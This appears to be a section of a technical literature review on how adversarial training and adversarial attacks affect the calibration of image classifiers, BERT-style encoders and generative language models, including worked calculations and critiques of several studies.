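With ten classes and $\lambda=5$, the true class gets a probability of 25% and each of the others about 8.3%. In one example, a ResNet-50 classifier correctly classified a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. After the inverse attack, its classification was still correct, but its confidence was 2.3%. An ordinary attack of the same size caused it to classify the photograph as "Eskimo" with 76% confidence.

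The inverse attack gave a conventionally trained ResNet-18 a signed gap of about −69 points, but this underconfidence was specific to direct attacks on the model. Random noise of the same maximum size left the model overconfident. When Cheng and colleagues ran images made against one network through another, all six signed gaps were positive, between 1.5 and 7 points.

The study doesn't establish that clean confidence falls below accuracy after PGD training. It reports that PGD training made a network somewhat more resistant to the inverse attack. This fits the usual goal of PGD training, which is to give the true label a high probability throughout the neighbourhood of each image. The networks most affected by the inverse attack were trained with two other methods, which deliberately lower confidence on perturbed images. One of these networks was also underconfident under ordinary PGD attacks.

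The preprint is unfinished and has two empty results tables. Its printed formula for the signed score subtracts confidence from accuracy, but its interpretation of the results only makes sense if the score is confidence minus accuracy.

### High-entropy targets in text

Kong and colleagues found that BERT was underconfident when trained with the part of their method that rewards high-entropy (evenly spread) predictions at shifted points. This part is meant to teach the model to be unsure about text unlike its training data.

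They varied the size of the shift on newsgroup posts and scientific abstracts. When the shift was much smaller than the default of 0.001, ECE rose sharply. They attributed this to underconfidence, because the shifted points lay too close to real text. When the shift was too large, the model became worse at recognising unfamiliar text. Their plots show ECE, not the signed gap, so underconfidence is their interpretation, but the training objective makes it very likely.

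A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the shift is so small that the model gives the same probabilities to the clean text and the shifted copy. Let $p$ be the probability of the true label, with the rest spread evenly over the other $K-1$ labels. Leaving out the method's other penalty, training minimises

$$-\log p+p\log p+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

The first term is the loss on the clean text, and the others are the negative entropy on the copy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

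$$\log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{p}$$

Even if the model could label every text correctly, this loss would hold its confidence at about 78% with two labels and about 40% with 20. With a larger shift, the model can distinguish the real text from the copy, so it can be confident on the real text and unsure on the copy.

Standard adversarial training uses the true label at both points. If the model gives that label the same probability $p$ at each, the loss is $-2\log p$, which keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1. Shrinking the radius therefore makes adversarial training more like ordinary training, whereas it puts the high-entropy objective in direct conflict with the clean labels. The radius study is a reason for caution about low-confidence targets, but its results don't predict how FreeLB or SMART will behave at a small radius.

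Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a similar method for images, pushes predictions on attacked images towards equal probabilities for all classes. In tests by Qin and colleagues, its calibration on clean images was about as good as ordinary training's on CIFAR-10 (an ECE of 2.37 points, compared with 2.49) but worse on CIFAR-100 (7.95, compared with 6.11).

None of the text comparisons by Kong, Kim or Raina and their colleagues reports underconfidence (a negative signed gap) after FreeLB, SMART or word-substitution training. However, the accuracy and ECE that Kim and colleagues report for SMART imply underconfidence on Yelp reviews, and their results for RIFT suggest it on sentence inference. The signed gaps that can be calculated for PGD and ASCC on film reviews are positive, which indicates overconfidence.

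### How much carries over from images to text

Perturbation radii can't be compared directly between images and text, because pixel values have a fixed range while embeddings vary in scale between models. A FreeLB radius of 0.6, for example, has no direct equivalent in pixels. The drop in accuracy on clean inputs gives a rough common measure of how hard the altered inputs are to learn. In the overview by Grabinski and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 architecture classified 94.5% of clean images correctly after conventional training and 79.8% after adversarial training. Another fell from 95.1% to between 87.5% and 89.7%, depending on the method. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to between 53.8% and 63.9%.

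In how little clean accuracy they lost, most of the text experiments resemble the mild training of Kireev and colleagues. That training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points and probably left the model overconfident. PGD and ASCC lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by only about 1 point. Underconfidence is more likely when a text model loses as much accuracy as the robust image models did, as with ASCC on IMDB, but Dong and colleagues did not measure calibration in that experiment.

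Training from scratch is probably not essential for underconfidence. Emde and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet model, and the results of their attacks still suggest that it was underconfident. But they fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on a very large dataset, whereas Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for at most ten epochs on 7,000 to 23,000 texts. A pretrained text encoder can fit so few examples quickly and then become more confident. Emde and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models also differ in data and architecture, so the larger ECE on CIFAR-10 can't be attributed to training from scratch.

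How completely a model fits the altered examples probably matters more. The CIFAR-10 network that was right on 79.8% of clean images was right on only 43.9% under attack. If it were calibrated on the attacked images, its confidence would have to be 36 points higher on clean images to be calibrated there too. Adversarial training works against such a difference because it makes the model give similar predictions for an image and its attacked copy.

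By contrast, Zhu and Rao's text models fitted their altered training texts almost perfectly, which in theory leads to overconfidence. One could test this explanation directly by increasing the radius for one text encoder until it can no longer fit the altered texts, and recording mean confidence at each step.

### Correcting underconfidence with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence exactly when all the logits are too small by the same factor. For example, a two-label model whose logits are half the right size gives 75% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, and 91% to answers that are right 99% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which corrects both confidence levels.

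A constant gap in probability is harder to correct with a single temperature. If confidence is 10 points too low everywhere, raising 85% to 95% takes a temperature of 0.59, but raising 55% to 65% takes 0.32. A temperature of 0.59 would raise 55% to only about 58%.

The fitting procedure has to allow temperatures below 1. Kireev and colleagues searched from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose the temperature with the lowest ECE. Raina and colleagues deliberately made a DeBERTa model so underconfident that restoring its original confidence would take a temperature of roughly one millionth, far below that range. Adversarially trained image classifiers are much less underconfident than this.

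Temperature scaling does little to help a classifier separate its right answers from its wrong ones. With two labels, it never changes the order of the confidence scores, and with more labels it usually changes it only slightly. Grabinski and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this was 93.3% for a conventional network and 88.5% for an adversarially trained one of the same architecture. After scaling, the adversarially trained network would therefore still be a little worse at flagging its own errors on clean images. Under a PGD attack, however, it scored 96.4% and the conventional network scored 27.8%.

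Correcting a model's underconfidence on clean inputs also leaves it more prone to overconfidence under attack. Emde and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet model started out underconfident, so an attack that raised its confidence left it almost perfectly calibrated. If a developer had first raised the model's confidence to match its accuracy on clean inputs, the same attack would probably have made it overconfident.

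## Generative language models

There is less evidence on calibration for models that generate text, such as Llama and GPT. In a small 2023 experiment, adversarial training barely changed GPT-2's expected calibration error (ECE), but the model was used as a classifier rather than to generate text. Studies from 2026 train larger models on altered inputs but mainly measure accuracy or output stability.

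### Three measures of confidence

A generative model gives a probability for every possible next token, whereas a classifier gives one probability per label. Researchers derive confidence from a generative model's output in several ways.

One measure is the probability of the answer itself. In a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of a single token, such as the letter B. For a longer answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is a product:

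$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A ten-token answer has a probability of only 0.60 if each token has a probability of 0.95. The model also splits an answer's probability among its different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris" for a question about France's capital.

Agreement between samples avoids some of this. The researcher draws $K$ answers to the same question and calculates the share that match the most common one. The result depends on the number of samples and the sampling temperature. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement among five samples averages 70%, because the share is calculated for whichever answer appears most often in the sample. At a temperature near zero, the model repeats the same answer almost every time, however uncertain it is.

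Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its answer, such as "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) compute it from the output text alone, so their method works for closed models whose probabilities users can't see. They use four prompts. With the first three, the model gives an answer and a percentage directly, reasons first, or gives a percentage for each step as well as an overall one. With the fourth, they sample several reasoned answers, keep the most common answer and average the stated percentages. This average doesn't measure agreement between the answers, since five conflicting answers at 90% each still average 90%.

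Adversarial training can change some of these measures without changing others. Suppose it divides all of a model's logits by 1.33, as it did in the bell-curve example. If the model chooses between two answer letters, a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.84, and agreement over many samples falls with it. But a model that always writes the most probable token will produce the same text as before, including the same stated percentage. ECE would therefore change for token probability and agreement but not for stated confidence.

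Changing only the prompt can also shift a model's stated confidence substantially. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 87.1% when Obadinma and Zhu asked for an answer and a percentage directly, and 61.0% when they asked for a percentage at each step. Any test of how training affects stated confidence therefore has to keep the prompt fixed.

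### GPT-2 as a classifier

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, on SST-2 film reviews. They added a classification layer to the last token's features, so the model produced label probabilities, as BERT does, instead of text. The table gives averages over three seeds, with ECE over the same 11 test sets as for RoBERTa. The last column gives the chance that a film review gets higher confidence than a text from an unrelated dataset.

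| Training | Clean accuracy | Other sources | Adversarial sets | ECE | Unrelated text ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.99 | 84.33 | 62.38 | 8.01 | 95.30 |
| One-step shift | 94.92 | 84.19 | 63.58 | 7.90 | 95.81 |
| Weight consolidation | 94.88 | 80.72 | 61.80 | 9.06 | 93.57 |
| RoAST | 95.03 | 81.91 | 64.96 | 8.52 | 97.16 |

The one-step embedding shift lowered GPT-2's ECE by 0.11 points, compared with 1.60 for RoBERTa on the same task. The paper does not report how much GPT-2's results vary between seeds, but a change this small is probably noise. Average accuracy over the 11 sets rose by about 0.5 points, which could explain the whole improvement in ECE.

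RoAST, which adds restricted weight updates to the shift, raised GPT-2's ECE by half a point, while average accuracy stayed about the same. Kim and colleagues nevertheless report an average relative improvement of 5.07% over five measures. That improvement depends on the last column of the table, which shows that GPT-2's confidence became better at separating film reviews from unrelated text. The average over the other four measures is about −3.5%, because both ECE and accuracy on other sources got worse.

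Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods and their settings may suit encoders better, because researchers had developed most of them on models such as BERT. The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a real difference between the two kinds of model. It also didn't test agreement or stated confidence, because the model generated no answers.

### Fine-tuning larger models on altered inputs

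Developers rarely update all the weights of a large model. They often use LoRA instead, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) combines LoRA and similar methods with adversarial training. The basic version takes one step in embedding space, typically of size 0.0001 per entry, and trains on the shifted embeddings.

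This worked less well for generating answers, so they developed a version that uses whole texts. GPT-5.2 writes several variants of each training example, including paraphrases and typing errors, and the model trains on the variant with the highest loss. They tested it on two question-answering datasets with only 200 training examples each. For SQuAD, the table gives the share of answers that exactly match the reference, and for TweetQA, a word-overlap score (F1). The noisy texts contain random changes that were not chosen to fool the model.

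| Training | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, words swapped | TweetQA, clean | TweetQA, letters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 58.92 | 32.44 | 68.09 | 51.56 |
| FreeLB | 57.00 | 31.64 | 76.57 | 60.59 |
| SMART | 52.64 | 28.44 | 66.71 | 49.54 |
| GPT-5.2 variants | 59.84 | 35.08 | 80.81 | 65.55 |

The SQuAD model was Llama-3.2-1B and the TweetQA model was Llama-2-7B. FreeLB lowered both SQuAD scores and raised both TweetQA scores, by as much as 9 points. SMART lowered all four scores. Because accuracy shifted this much and in both directions, the effect on calibration could easily differ between the two tasks too.

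Results from full fine-tuning may not apply to LoRA. In the same study, on a small part of Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, the one-step method raised DeBERTa's clean accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA but by only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning. If confidence had stayed the same, the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) would have fallen by the same amounts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, studied summaries, which have no single correct label. They fine-tuned BART, Flan-T5 and Mistral-7B with LoRA and penalised the parts of a summary whose meaning changed most when the source text changed. They measured how much word overlap with the reference summary fell, how similar in meaning the summaries of the original and altered texts were, and what share of their words differed. On biomedical articles, altering the text lowered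 Mistral-7B's overlap score by an average of 7.5% with their method, 12.4% with SMART and 13.0% with R3F, which uses random shifts. The main comparison has no model with standard LoRA training, so it doesn't show what SMART changed. A model that produces the same wrong summary every time could also score well on these measures of stability.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether evidence supports a claim. They used fixed rules to change the numbers in the claims, and changed the labels where necessary. For example, they changed an unemployment rate of "3.5%" to "six percent", which made a true claim false. Like LM-TOAST, this is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training.

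Their results show why such training could matter for calibration. After fine-tuning on the original claims alone, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly judged 95.8% of the true claims but only 8.7% of the claims that an edit had made false. Fine-tuning on a mixture of original and edited claims raised accuracy on the false claims to 97.7% and lowered accuracy on the true claims only to 93.2%.

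These accuracies limit the possible calibration error. With two labels, confidence in the chosen label is at least 50%, so the first model's ECE on the edited claims must be at least 41 points. The second model's ECE could be that high only if its mean confidence were about 61% or lower, which seems unlikely after fine-tuning. Training on edited claims therefore almost certainly improved calibration on such claims, because the model got more of them right. It may have had a different effect on ordinary claims, where accuracy was already high.

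One kind of edit replaces a number in a claim with "#" symbols. The dataset labels the edited claim false, which is questionable because a reader might say that nobody can judge it. GPT-5.4 Pro, without fine-tuning, called only 17% of these claims false, while the fine-tuned model called all of them false. High confidence that these claims are false would match the dataset's labels but not necessarily readers' judgement.

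None of these three studies lists a calibration measure among its main evaluation metrics. They also don't cover adversarial safety training for chat models, in which developers shift embeddings or internal activations to provoke harmful answers and train the model to refuse. Abouzaid and colleagues, who tested FreeLB on Llama 3 8B, don't cover it either.

### Stated confidence under attack

Obadinma and Zhu attacked existing chat models and didn't compare training methods, so their main results show how stated confidence behaves without added adversarial training. They first tested the models on the adversarial film reviews in AdvGLUE. The reviews lowered accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. If accuracy fell by 20 points and confidence by 5, for example, a model would become 15 points more overconfident.

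Attacks that targeted the model's stated confidence lowered it more. They reduced confidence on under 5% to 85% of questions, depending on the model, the prompt and the attack. Where they succeeded, confidence fell by about 20 points on average. Prompts that produced lower confidence to begin with, especially the one asking for a percentage at each step, were the easiest to attack.

Larger models were also vulnerable. Two attacks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o lowered mean stated confidence by 4 to 7 points and changed 13% to 27% of the answers that had been right. Some wrong answers also changed and may have become right, so these figures don't give the net change in accuracy. Lower confidence can improve calibration if a model was overconfident before the attack. The study's main measures are changes in confidence and in answers, which are not enough to calculate ECE.

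Obadinma and Zhu also found that most of the common defences did little to protect stated confidence or made matters worse. This is a reason to test any defence directly on the percentages a model writes, even if the defence protects the model's answers.

### A proposal to align sensitivity and uncertainty

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes a training method that would address calibration explicitly. Its starting point is that a model should be unsure about a text if small changes to that text alter its prediction. The paper defines a score for each input $x$:

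$$\mathrm{SUA}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\bigr)\Bigr]-\lambda H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x'$ is an altered copy, $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions, $H$ is the entropy of the clean prediction, and $\lambda$ balances $D$ against $H$. The training loss adds a consistency penalty and a penalty on positive scores to the ordinary loss.

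Suppose a two-label model gives an answer a probability of 0.99 on a clean text and 0.60 on its altered copy. With $\lambda=1$, the KL divergence is 0.46 and the entropy of the clean prediction is 0.06, so the score is 0.40. If the model gave 0.70 and 0.60, the score would be −0.59 and the penalty would disappear. But 0.70 is far too low if the model is right on 99% of such clean texts. The penalty can therefore encourage underconfidence on clean text, and only the ordinary loss counteracts this.

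The paper's theoretical support is weak. According to one theorem, the amount by which sensitivity exceeds entropy sets a lower bound on ECE, apart from an allowance for bin width and estimation noise. A model that is always right and 100% confident on clean text is a counterexample, because its ECE on that text is zero even if its answer changes on every altered copy. BERT comes fairly close to this on SNLI, where it is well calibrated on clean text but almost always wrong under TextFooler attacks.

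Another theorem is meant to limit the risk of error on altered inputs, but the paper calculates that risk as if the correct answer were drawn from the model's own probabilities. If each error counts as 1, the risk is 100% minus the model's confidence, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer has a calculated risk of zero. The bound therefore doesn't limit how often the model is wrong.

The paper doesn't name its model or datasets, so it doesn't establish that anyone ran the experiments. Its figures, including the higher ECE reported after ordinary adversarial training, therefore can't count as evidence about language models.
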